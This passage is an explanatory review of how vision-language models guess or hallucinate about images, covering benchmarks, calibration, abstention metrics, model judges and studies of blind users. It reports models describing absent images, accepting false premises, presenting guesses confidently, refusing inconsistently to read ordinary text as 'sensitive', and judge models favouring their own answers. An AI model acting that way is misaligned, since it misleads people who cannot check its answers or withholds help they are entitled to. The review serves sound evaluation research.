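where *H* stands for the uncertainty about the answer, given what follows the bar. If the question alone almost settles the answer, the image has little left to contribute.

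Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90% of training questions of the form "Is there a remote control on the sofa?" Without the image, the uncertainty about the answer is about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a 90% probability is therefore already more than halfway from 1 bit to a perfect score of 0. Training then puts little pressure on the model to use the image, especially for questions whose usual answer is right most of the time.

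Across the ten subject areas in the paper, adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. At least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions, although at least one lucky guess is more likely with five models than with one.

The paper's hypothesis about missing images, which the usual training doesn't cover, is that the model fills the gap with the images it would expect to go with the question:

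$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{v} \hat{p}(v \mid q)\; p(a \mid v, q)$$

The model in effect averages the answers *a* over possible images *v*, weighted by how often each kind of image accompanies a question like *q*. People tend to photograph things, and ask about them, when there is something noteworthy to see, so the model's answers lean towards noteworthy images. This fits an experiment by Asadi and colleagues, who asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. The model's answers named a disease far more often than they said "normal".

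If questions about home monitoring follow the same pattern, a model given a blank frame and asked "Where did she fall?" would tend to describe a fall. This has not been established, but it is easy to test.

### Swapping the picture

It is harder to tell whether a model has used an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone cannot show this, and compares each response with the model's response when the image is absent. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a model may detect that the image is missing and respond differently for that reason. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested detected a missing image more often in the chat apps than through the programming interfaces.

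A tester can check whether a model is using the image by asking the same question about a different picture and seeing whether the answer changes. A model that ignores images gives the same spread of answers whichever picture it is shown. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* bases its formal definition of ignoring the image on this property.

A test could use 100 pairs of living-room photos, with a medicine container on the sofa arm in only one photo of each pair. A model that always answers "no" to the question "Is there a medicine container on the sofa arm?" is right on half of the 200 photos. That score alone might be mistaken for difficulty with small objects, but comparing the answers within each pair shows that the model gives the same answer whether or not the container is there.

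The replacement photo in a swap test needs to be chosen carefully. An unchanged answer proves nothing if it is right for both photos, and a changed answer may only show that the model reacts to the room. Swapping in a photo of an unrelated street instead tests whether the model flags a mismatch between the picture and the question.

Blurring the picture, as Zhou and colleagues did, requires similar care, because a model may still answer correctly when the general scene is enough. But when the question is which container is on the sofa arm, the general scene leads the model to answer "remote control".

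### Questions that assume their own answer

Asking "Which pill did she take?" assumes that she took one. If the photo shows a closed container, an honest reply would correct that assumption, but a model that accepts it only has to choose a pill. "Did she take a pill?" allows the answer "no", and "Can you tell from this photo whether she took a pill?" makes "I can't tell" a direct answer.

Accepting the assumption in a question is usually sensible. Someone who asks what colour the car is has normally seen a car, and most questions in the training data fit their pictures. The wording of a question is therefore evidence about the scene, but it is poor evidence when the person asking can't see the scene, as is usual in assistive monitoring. The son may have phrased his question that way only because he hopes she took her pills.

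All 200 questions in the mirage experiment refer to a picture that doesn't exist. Asadi and colleagues strengthened this false premise by adding an instruction, typical of evaluation prompts, to base all statements on the visual evidence. Most of the models then described the absent image 90% to 100% of the time.

They also added the false line "Number of attachments: 1". Mirages became much more common through the programming interfaces, and the chat apps lost most of their advantage. The models accepted a claim about their own input that the input contradicted. This is a narrow form of agreement with the user, since the line looks like technical information and expresses no opinion. A son who writes "She's taken her pills, hasn't she?" applies a different kind of pressure by offering a conclusion and inviting the model to confirm it.

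Telling a model that it may decline to answer doesn't reliably prevent a guess either. Kalai and colleagues asked the text model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Adding "say if you're not sure" to every question may get more honest answers from some models, but an app can't rely on it.

### Why a confident answer may be wrong

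A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster, whose predicted chance of rain should match how often it rains.

Pretraining encourages calibration. Suppose that in a certain kind of blurred photo the object is a remote 60% of the time and a medicine container 40%. If the model gives "remote" a probability *p*, its average loss is

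$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6, so any other probability costs the model something.

Training that rewards only right answers favours a model that always gives the most likely answer. Suppose an unclear object is a remote in 60% of cases and medicine in 40%. A model that said "remote" 60% of the time and "medicine" 40% would be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always said "remote", it would be right in 60%. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of saying "remote" towards 1, although the chance that this answer is right is still 60%. This is a simplified picture of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good answers. It agrees with OpenAI's own data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement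 learning and less so afterwards.

The confidence a model expresses is also different from its internal probabilities. When it writes "I'm 90% sure", it predicts those words like any others, and the number need not match the probability it gave to "remote". That probability can also understate how sure the model is, because it may be split between "remote", "remote control" and "controller". But once the model has written "remote", it may give very high probabilities to every word that follows, because they fit the name it has already chosen.

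In the mirage study, GPT-5.1 answered 76% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the images and about 48% without them. The study found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in the models' reasoning with and without images, so a listener who judged by how sure the model sounded would have trusted both sets of answers equally.

Poor calibration also makes the threshold rule fail. If a model is told to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, but it assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, it will follow the instruction, answer every question and lose an average of 3 points on each. To detect this, Kalai and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds and checking whether the model's error rate falls as it should when the threshold rises. They call a model that passes this test "behaviourally calibrated". The test doesn't depend on how the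 model expresses uncertainty.

### Equally able models guess at different rates

If guessing were simply a sign of low ability, better models would do it less. Results from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, show that the two can come apart. It asks factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and contains no images. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

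$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, shortly before revising the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the firm's results page, 68%, but it also guessed often. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, or about 69% of those it didn't get right.

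The first version of the test showed the same split. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate but guessed at different rates, while the much less knowledgeable Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed far less than either. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the new leader in accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro, had a very high hallucination rate. The last column of the table is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions that the model did not get right.

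| Model, 2025 | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% |

Haiku gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 because it declined to answer more often. When either model did answer, it was wrong slightly more than half the time, so an answer from Haiku deserved no more trust than one from GPT-5.

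A model can also guess less often without becoming less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis reported that accuracy rose by 4 points from Sol to Astra. The rate fell further at Google, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon about a year later. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the two Google figures come from different versions of the test, but that change can hardly explain so large a drop.

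OpenAI reports much lower hallucination rates for its two models than Artificial Analysis does. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company then changed to 2% and 9.4%. Artificial Analysis uses hard questions and leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so its percentages are much higher than an error rate across ordinary use would be. Both sets of figures show the newer model hallucinating less.

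None of this shows how often the same models guess about a photo. A model may have learned to decline an obscure question about tax law and still name the blurred object on the sofa arm, because "What is this?" resembles questions it can answer. The net score also sets a low bar for household uses such as checking whether a parent has taken her medicine. It deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of *t* = 0.5, so a model tuned to it should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

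## How are wrong and unsupported answers measured?

The oldest measures for images count the objects a model names that are not in the picture. Researchers still use them, although they reveal little about guessing. Newer tests include questions that can't be answered from the picture, and give a model some credit for declining to answer.

### Counting objects that are not there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR because the usual scores, which compare a caption's wording with human captions, could favour an invented object. In one of their examples, a caption that seated a woman on a nonexistent bench beat a correct caption on two of three such scores. CHAIR has two versions:

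$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

If a photo shows a cat, a couch and a medicine container, and the caption reads "A cat sleeps on a couch beside a remote", one of the three named objects is absent. CHAIR*ᵢ* is therefore 1/3, and the caption counts as containing a hallucination. On a standard set of test photos, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from 2018 models contained a hallucination.

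CHAIR's software checks captions only for objects in the COCO labels and their synonyms. The labels include remotes but not medicine containers. CHAIR therefore counts an error when a caption calls a medicine container a remote, but it doesn't show whether the model misrecognised the container or made up a remote. It counts no error when a caption calls a remote a medicine container or leaves the object out.

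The result also depends on how the tester asks for the caption. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the model LLaVA two instructions that mean much the same. LLaVA hallucinated 10.5% of the objects it named when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description", which also produced captions about 40% longer.

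### Yes-or-no questions about objects

The same paper proposed an alternative called POPE, which asks "Is there a … in the image?" about one object at a time. It uses 500 COCO photos with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

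$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. One of the five models in the 2023 study did this on two of POPE's three versions, and LLaVA came close, answering "yes" to at least 95% of questions. The POPE paper presents the benchmark as more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 barely changed when the questions were reworded. But all four of LLaVA's scores were between 66.7% and 68.7%, about what a model would get by always answering "yes", so the test is weak evidence that POPE is more stable.

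The three versions differ in how they choose the absent objects. For a photo of a living room, the random version might ask about a zebra. The "popular" version asks about the absent objects that appear most often in the whole collection, such as a person. The "adversarial" version asks about the absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the photo. If the photo shows a sofa and a television, it could well ask about a remote control.

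InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, had an accuracy of 88.7% on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Its recall hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop came from questions about absent objects. Calculated from the published figures, its rate of wrongly answering "yes" to these questions was about 16% when the objects were random, 31% when they were common and 45% when they fitted the scene. A benchmark that asked only about objects unlikely to appear in the scene would have missed most of this weakness.

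POPE takes its answers from the COCO labels, some of which are wrong. In *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabelled all 500 photos. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because a teddy bear might count as a "bear". For "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Most of the false "yes" labels came from human annotators misrecognising similar or related objects, such as labelling a scooter as a motorcycle.

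With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models by F1. The change was smaller than the drop in rank suggests, because only 1.3 points had separated the original top ten. A more basic problem is that many models now get over 90% of both kinds of question right, which makes them hard to tell apart.

POPE is still used. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SpecLook*, tested their system on it in November 2026 and also reported results with the corrected labels. The correction alone raised one comparison model's accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points, depending on the version.

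### Questions that the picture cannot answer

Neither measure separates guesses from answers based on the image. A model that always says "yes", even when it can't make out what is on the sofa arm, will be marked correct on half of POPE's questions. It gets no credit for replying "I can't tell", and Ding and Zhang scored unanswered questions as wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) similarly criticizes most current evaluations for assuming that every question has an answer.

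To catch a guess, a test needs questions that the image cannot settle, because any definite answer to one of them must be unsupported.

The best-known source of these questions is VizWiz, a dataset built from a phone app for blind people (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018, *VizWiz Grand Challenge*). Users took a photo, recorded a spoken question about it and got an answer from a person or a program. The researchers later collected ten new answers from online workers for each of 31,173 questions. Workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the photo was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the information. At least half of the workers chose one of these replies for 28.63% of the questions, including "What type of pills are these?"

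VizWiz reflects real needs and uses real photos, so it is more relevant to assistive use than COCO, but it has two drawbacks as a test of guessing about medicine. First, the researchers removed prescriptions as private information, so the medicine labels that matter most are probably under-represented. Second, many of the unanswerable questions can be identified by their bad photos. A classifier that received only the photo predicted which questions were unanswerable nearly as well as one that also received the question (average precision of 64 against 71.7, out of 100). A model could therefore score well by declining whenever a photo is blurred, without working out whether the question needs the blurred detail.

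Other tests create unanswerable questions by editing answerable ones. According to *Dr. No* (2026), UNK-VQA swaps nouns, attributes or scenes, while MM-UPD pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version, made for example by removing the correct option. MM-UPD's "dual accuracy" gives credit only if the model answers the solvable version and abstains on the unsolvable one, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

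Editing can leave traces, however. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a classifier on MM-UPD's questions and options without the pictures, and it correctly distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions 90% of the time. They built a replacement, VAD-R, from unedited photos and discarded questions whose wording revealed whether they had an answer. On VAD-R, a classifier given only the text or only the picture did no better than chance.

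He and Chen then asked eleven models the same questions in two ways. Given only the photo and the question, the eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the three closed models on 16.3%. When asked instead whether the question could be answered, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. But the open models also classified 23% of the answerable questions as unanswerable, and the closed models 32%.

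How a test lets a model abstain therefore matters as much as its questions. Results from a test with an "unanswerable" option can't predict how a model will answer in an app where someone simply asks "What is this?" The direct-question rates may be too pessimistic for everyday use, because He and Chen selected questions with few verbal clues.

### Coverage, risk and the price of a mistake

Once a system may abstain, accuracy is no longer enough to compare it with others. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought two measures from earlier work on classifiers to questions about images. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

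$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{answered}}$$

They also proposed a single score, "effective reliability", which gives credit for right answers, subtracts a cost *c* for each wrong one and counts an abstention as zero. Leaving aside partial credit, the total is

$$\text{score} = \text{right} - c \times \text{wrong}$$

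and dividing by the number of questions gives the average. The cost *c* plays the same part as the penalty in the threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

Suppose system A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. System B answers 70 of them, gets 56 right and abstains on the other 30. The last column shows a system that never answers.

| | System A | System B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
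| Right | 60 | 56 | 0 |
| Wrong | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 56% | 0% |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 40% | 20% | undefined |
| Right minus wrong (*c* = 1) | 20 | 42 | 0 |
| Right minus ten times wrong (*c* = 10) | −340 | −84 | 0 |

A has higher accuracy, while B has lower selective risk and a higher score on right minus wrong. If B is the same model as A with the option to abstain, abstaining lost it 4 right answers but avoided 26 wrong ones. Abstaining is therefore better unless the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 4/26, or about 15%, of the credit for a right one. If the penalty is ten times the credit, as it might be with medicine, neither system is worth using on these questions, because answering none of them would score higher.

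A model can lower its selective risk by answering fewer questions, so selective risk needs to be reported alongside coverage. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) shows the trade-off for one model on 300 questions. The model answered 98.7% of them with a risk of 23.6%. Raising the confidence required to answer reduced the risk to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage, and to 1.9% at 17.3% coverage. The last figure is based on one mistake in 52 answers, and a system with a true error rate of 5% would make at most one mistake in 52 answers about a quarter of the time.

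A model with high accuracy can still have low coverage at a low risk. Whitehead and colleagues found that the best models of 2022 correctly answered over 70% of the questions in a standard test. But when those models used their own probabilities to decide when to abstain, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions while keeping wrong answers to at most 1% of those given.

It also takes many questions to establish that a risk is low. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

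$$\epsilon \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The answers that Ding and Zhang's system accepts with most confidence were all correct across 182 images, from which they calculate a 95% upper limit of 1.63% on the error rate for such answers. To show with the same confidence that a home assistant is more than 99% reliable about pills, a tester would need 299 independent cases without an error.

None of these measures depends on whether an abstention was justified. B's 30 abstentions might all concern clear photos that it should have been able to describe. Some of its 56 right answers might also be lucky guesses. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem with a score called decision utility. On VizWiz, this score gives credit for right answers and for abstentions on questions labelled unanswerable, and zero for everything else. The sample had 166 unanswerable questions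 out of 512, so a system that never answers would score 32%. The paper also reports effective reliability, to check that the method being tested still improves results when abstentions earn no credit.

### When a model grades the answers

Replies in assistive use are often whole sentences of description and advice, which are harder to grade than "yes" or "no". Human graders are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask another vision-language model to judge. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VIABLE*, tested in May 2026 whether such judges can be trusted with answers meant for blind and low-vision people. They sorted possible failures into twelve types:

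| Area | Failure | What is wrong with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Entity or attribute error | Wrong object, number or state, or an object that isn't there |
| Perception | Spatial mapping error | Wrong position or direction |
| Perception | Text or detail miss | Misread text, or a small but critical detail overlooked |
| Perception | Evidence omission | Critical visible information left out, or uncertainty not mentioned |
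| Cognition | Temporal or step error | Steps missing or in the wrong order |
| Cognition | Unjustified inference | Speculation presented as fact |
| Cognition | Internal contradiction | Two statements that conflict |
| Action | Safety violation | Risky advice, or no warning where one is needed |
| Action | Non-actionable guidance | Too vague to act on |
| Action | Proactive clarification failure | A definite answer to an unclear image, with no request for a new photo or more information |
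| Interaction | Redundant output | Repetition or irrelevant content that delays the answer |
| Interaction | Truncated output | Cut off before the essential information |

Calling a medicine container a remote is an entity error, as is reporting a remote on an empty sofa. Concluding from a closed container that "she has taken her pills" is an unjustified inference. Confidently naming a blurred shape is a clarification failure.

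The test material came from 10,595 questions with reference answers about video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written definitions and examples of each type of failure, and had it insert one or two failures into a good answer without changing the rest. In one case it changed "closes" to "opens again", which made the answer contradict itself. Two of the researchers checked 200 altered answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them and an unintended one in 6.8%.

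Seven models then acted as judges. Each received the images, the question and the altered answer, and could name up to two failure types. For answers with a single failure, a judge was counted as correct if either choice was right. Picking two of the twelve types at random would succeed 16.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best, at 52.6%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 45.9%. The best of the five smaller open models reached 24.6%, and the weakest, at 14.9%, did worse than chance. When an answer contained two failures, GPT-5.4 found at least one in 78.9% of cases but both in only 20.6%.

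Even the two strongest judges had persistent trouble detecting evidence omissions, internal contradictions and clarification failures. Clarification failures are the closest match to guessing about an unclear photo, so the judges were weak at detecting the error that a test of guessing must detect.

The 52.6% measures whether a judge can name the type of failure, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Several types overlap. For example, a definite answer to a blurred image is also an unjustified inference, and a judge that chose only the second label would get no credit. Every answer in this part of the study contained a failure, so the score doesn't show how often a judge would object to a good answer. The researchers note that natural errors may be subtler than inserted ones. GPT-5.4 has since had several successors, which may judge better.

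A second experiment asked the judges to choose between two answers, presented in both orders. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the reference answer both times in 94.2% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 73.3%. These rates suggest strong favouritism, although some of the choices may have been sound because a model's own answer could be better than the reference. Comparing good answers with altered copies avoids that problem, and in that test GPT-5.4 chose the good answer in both orders only 65.4% of the time. Some smaller judges favoured longer answers. MiniCPM-V4.5, for example, chose a padded version of the same answer in 80.3% of pairs.

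Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same verdict in all three runs for 87.6% of answers but identified under a quarter of the single failures, so asking a judge several times doesn't reliably catch the failures it misses. Training it on 10,000 examples hardly helped. Giving judges tools to locate objects and measure depth, and having them check for types of failure in stages, raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points. In a small trial, two blind or low-vision participants preferred answers revised using these judges' feedback in 67.5% of comparisons, although they were rating clarity and usefulness and could not check the answers against the images.

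A weak judge distorts more than the overall level of a score. Let *g* be the true share of replies that are guesses, *s* the share of guesses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of other replies that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is then

$$\text{reported rate} = s\,g + f\,(1-g)$$

If a judge model flags 50% of guesses and wrongly flags 10% of other replies, a system that guesses in 10% of its replies gets a reported rate of 14%, and one that guesses in 30% gets 22%. The 20-point difference between the systems is reported as 8 points. Researchers can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts to estimate how often it catches guesses and how often it wrongly flags other replies. They need to check a separate sample for each system, because the judge may miss more guesses in answers that resemble its own.

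When people have already decided which questions are unanswerable, as in VizWiz, a judge only has to determine from the text whether a reply gives an answer or declines. If the judge must also decide whether the photo was clear enough, the evaluation relies on the skill that GPT-5.4 lacked.

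## How often do blind and low-vision people get wrong answers about objects?

For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people asked GPT-4o about photos they took in daily life, and about a quarter of its answers contained something false. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which describes this diary study, comes closest to measuring how often people get wrong answers in ordinary use. Other researchers have tested models on larger sets of photos and videos that blind people recorded. All of these studies used models from 2024 or 2025. The leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes, but these studies can't show how many fewer.

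### Two weeks of everyday questions

The participants were aged 19 to 75, and all of them already used Seeing AI or Be My AI. The researchers built an iPhone app, VisionPal, that works much like those products. A participant took a photo, GPT-4o described it in one sentence, and the participant could then ask questions about it and fill in a short survey. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to include details that would help a blind person, but didn't tell it what to do when it was unsure.

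The study produced 551 diary entries between October and December 2024, and three researchers compared the model's replies with the photos. They found nothing false in 91.8% of the first descriptions. They counted any claim without matching visual evidence as a hallucination, so their figures include misrecognitions. In one error, a participant photographed a charger for watch batteries, and the model called it a dial controller for adjusting volume or light levels.

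The model did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked at least one follow-up question in 68% of entries, and the researchers judged that 549 of these questions could be answered from the photo.

| Reply to an answerable question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
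| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

The drop from 91.8% for descriptions to 56.6% for answers exaggerates the difference in accuracy. A description passed if it contained nothing false, even if it left a lot out, while an answer had to address the whole question. Declined questions and technical failures also lowered the figure for answers. About 8% of descriptions contained something false, compared with 122 of the 468 answers, a selective risk of 26% at 85% coverage.

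That is still a threefold difference. A likely reason is that the model can limit a description to whatever is large and clear, but must answer a question about one particular detail, which is often small.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite earlier findings that models become less reliable as conversations get longer as another possible reason for wrong answers. But their participants asked only 1.7 questions per conversation on average, so length can't explain much here. They also suspect that training on human ratings has taught models to give plausible answers instead of expressing uncertainty. This fits the argument that scoring encourages guessing, but the diary study couldn't test it because it didn't compare models trained in different ways.

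The model had the most trouble reading text. It answered 118 of the 156 questions that asked for text or information from graphics, and 54 of those answers (46%) contained something false, such as a wrong cooking time, temperature or portion size. Among its answers to all other questions, 19% contained something false, which is still more than twice the rate for descriptions.

The model answered 58% of the 121 identification questions fully correctly. Many of these questions asked for a more exact name than the description had given, such as the name of the anime character a figurine represented. The model did better on questions about features such as colour, answering 77% correctly. About a third of its replies to the 21 questions about location contained false information.

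These rates leave out many of the situations in which a model might guess. Participants asked 626 questions, and the accuracy figures exclude the 77 that the photos couldn't settle. The researchers note that when text was unreadable, the model gave confident-sounding answers instead of abstaining. Yet all 59 abstentions in the table were on questions that the photo could answer. Nearly half concerned text, and the model abstained on most of these because it treated the content as sensitive. It did so inconsistently, refusing to read one participant's letter but transcribing another's in full, including details of his salary.

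So participants learned little about whether the photo was clear enough when they heard "I can't help with that," or about whether the text was legible when they heard a definite answer.

Participants nevertheless rated the information as trustworthy, at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys (6%) included one of the two lowest trust ratings, and those ratings usually came from people who had been able to check the information. One man asked whether his cheese had any blue mould, and the model replied that none was visible, but a friend who was with him saw the mould. Without the friend, he would have had little reason to doubt that answer more than a correct one.

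The participants were experienced users who knew that researchers would see their photos. The researchers had also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Each participant contributed between 5 and 62 entries, so the totals depend heavily on the most active people. The improvement over older technology is still clear. In the same researchers' previous diary study, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of 316 descriptions matched what a person would have said about the scene. Matching a person's description is a stricter test than having no hallucinations, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

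### Products in blurred, cropped and rotated photos

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, measured how many errors came from photo quality, which the diary study doesn't show. They used 1,859 VizWiz photos that blind users took of household products. Of these, 729 were clean and 1,130 had a clear problem, usually blur, bad framing or rotation.

Four models captioned every photo, and four researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption had to get the product, the brand and the variety right, so "beans" would not be enough for a can of Great Value light red kidney beans.

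| Problem in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any problem | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
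| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any combination of problems | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 failed on only 11 of the 729 clean photos but on a quarter of the flawed ones. Since it recognised nearly everything in the clean photos, a lack of knowledge about American groceries can't be the main cause of its failures. For all four models, every pair of flaws lowered accuracy more than either flaw did alone, and 59% of the flawed photos had more than one.

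GPT-4.1 and Llama did worst on photos that were only blurred, Gemini on photos that were only badly framed, and Molmo on photos that were only rotated, although there were just 55 of those. The researchers also used a statistical model called a regression to separate the effects of the different problems. In that model, blur cut GPT-4.1's odds of a correct caption by 94%, from about 61 to 1 to just under 4 to 1. This means its share of correct captions fell from 98% to 79%.

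Packaging mattered less than users expected. On the flawed photos, GPT-4.1 identified 77% of products with only a rounded label, such as cans and bottles, and 74% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large text panel. Across the four models, rounded labels had no significant effect. Large text panels, such as nutrition tables, reduced the odds of a correct caption by 43.5%, but they helped when bad framing had cut off other clues. On clean photos of products with both a rounded label and a large text panel, Gemini, Llama and Molmo each got seven of nine right, but nine photos are too few to support much of a conclusion.

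Blind people in the same study had complained about rounded bottles, and they may well have been right. They often want the full instructions, but the test only covered the product's name, which manufacturers print in large letters.

Some of the wrong captions seem to come from strong expectations. In a badly framed photo, GPT-4.1 identified a blue 12-pack of Sprite Zero as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models identified it as Pepsi Zero. Gemini and Molmo both attributed a box of Select Choice granola bars to Quaker, a much better-known brand. Gemini also mistook a blurred can of kidney beans for sliced strawberries in syrup, and this error led it to describe a nonexistent Dole logo at the top of the can.

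The 25% failure rate combines misrecognized products with captions that named the right product but left out the brand or variety, and Garg and colleagues don't report the two separately. The prompt discouraged vague language, which may have made the models less likely to express doubt.

The choice of photos has the opposite effect. The researchers kept a photo only if at least three of five crowd workers could caption it and the team could confirm what it showed, sometimes by looking the product up online. In real use, people also send photos that nobody could identify. The study's mix of clean and flawed photos also differs from the mix in daily life, so averaging the two accuracy figures would not give an everyday error rate.

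### What users report about products

Before testing the models, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans in March 2025. All of them regularly used AI to describe images, and 77% used it at least weekly to identify products. About two thirds said they mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read food labels or identify an unknown item at home. When accuracy or safety mattered most, more people preferred human help.

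The respondents rated missing information as the most frequent error. A tool might say "beans" without giving the kind, or describe everything about a lipstick except its colour. They encountered completely invented captions less often. Their examples of misrecognition included a pregnancy test identified as a pen, a pair of boots as food, and green beans as spark plugs.

Users have a fair chance of catching errors like those by touch, because boots and food feel different. Confusing similar items can be more dangerous. One respondent's tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. Others reported that their tools described frozen shrimp as chicken and garlic powder as turmeric.

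The survey records the errors people remember, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because respondents couldn't report mistakes they never noticed. Two thirds of those who answered a question about the process said taking a good photo was the hardest part, which fits the photo test results. Most people needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted.

### Smaller models and questions about absent objects

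Many people might prefer a model that runs on their own device, because it keeps their photos private. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open models with between 3 and 11 billion parameters. They first surveyed 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment. Of these, 87% used or would use AI as a visual assistant, and inaccurate answers were the most common complaint.

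The researchers tested the seven models that could process video on 1,036 clips that blind and low-vision people had filmed of their own belongings, some with the object alone and some with other things around it. The models scored 52% to 70% on general household objects, such as a television remote, but only 21% to 44% on assistive ones, such as a Braille display. In one example, a model mistook a liquid level indicator, which warns a blind person that a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup.

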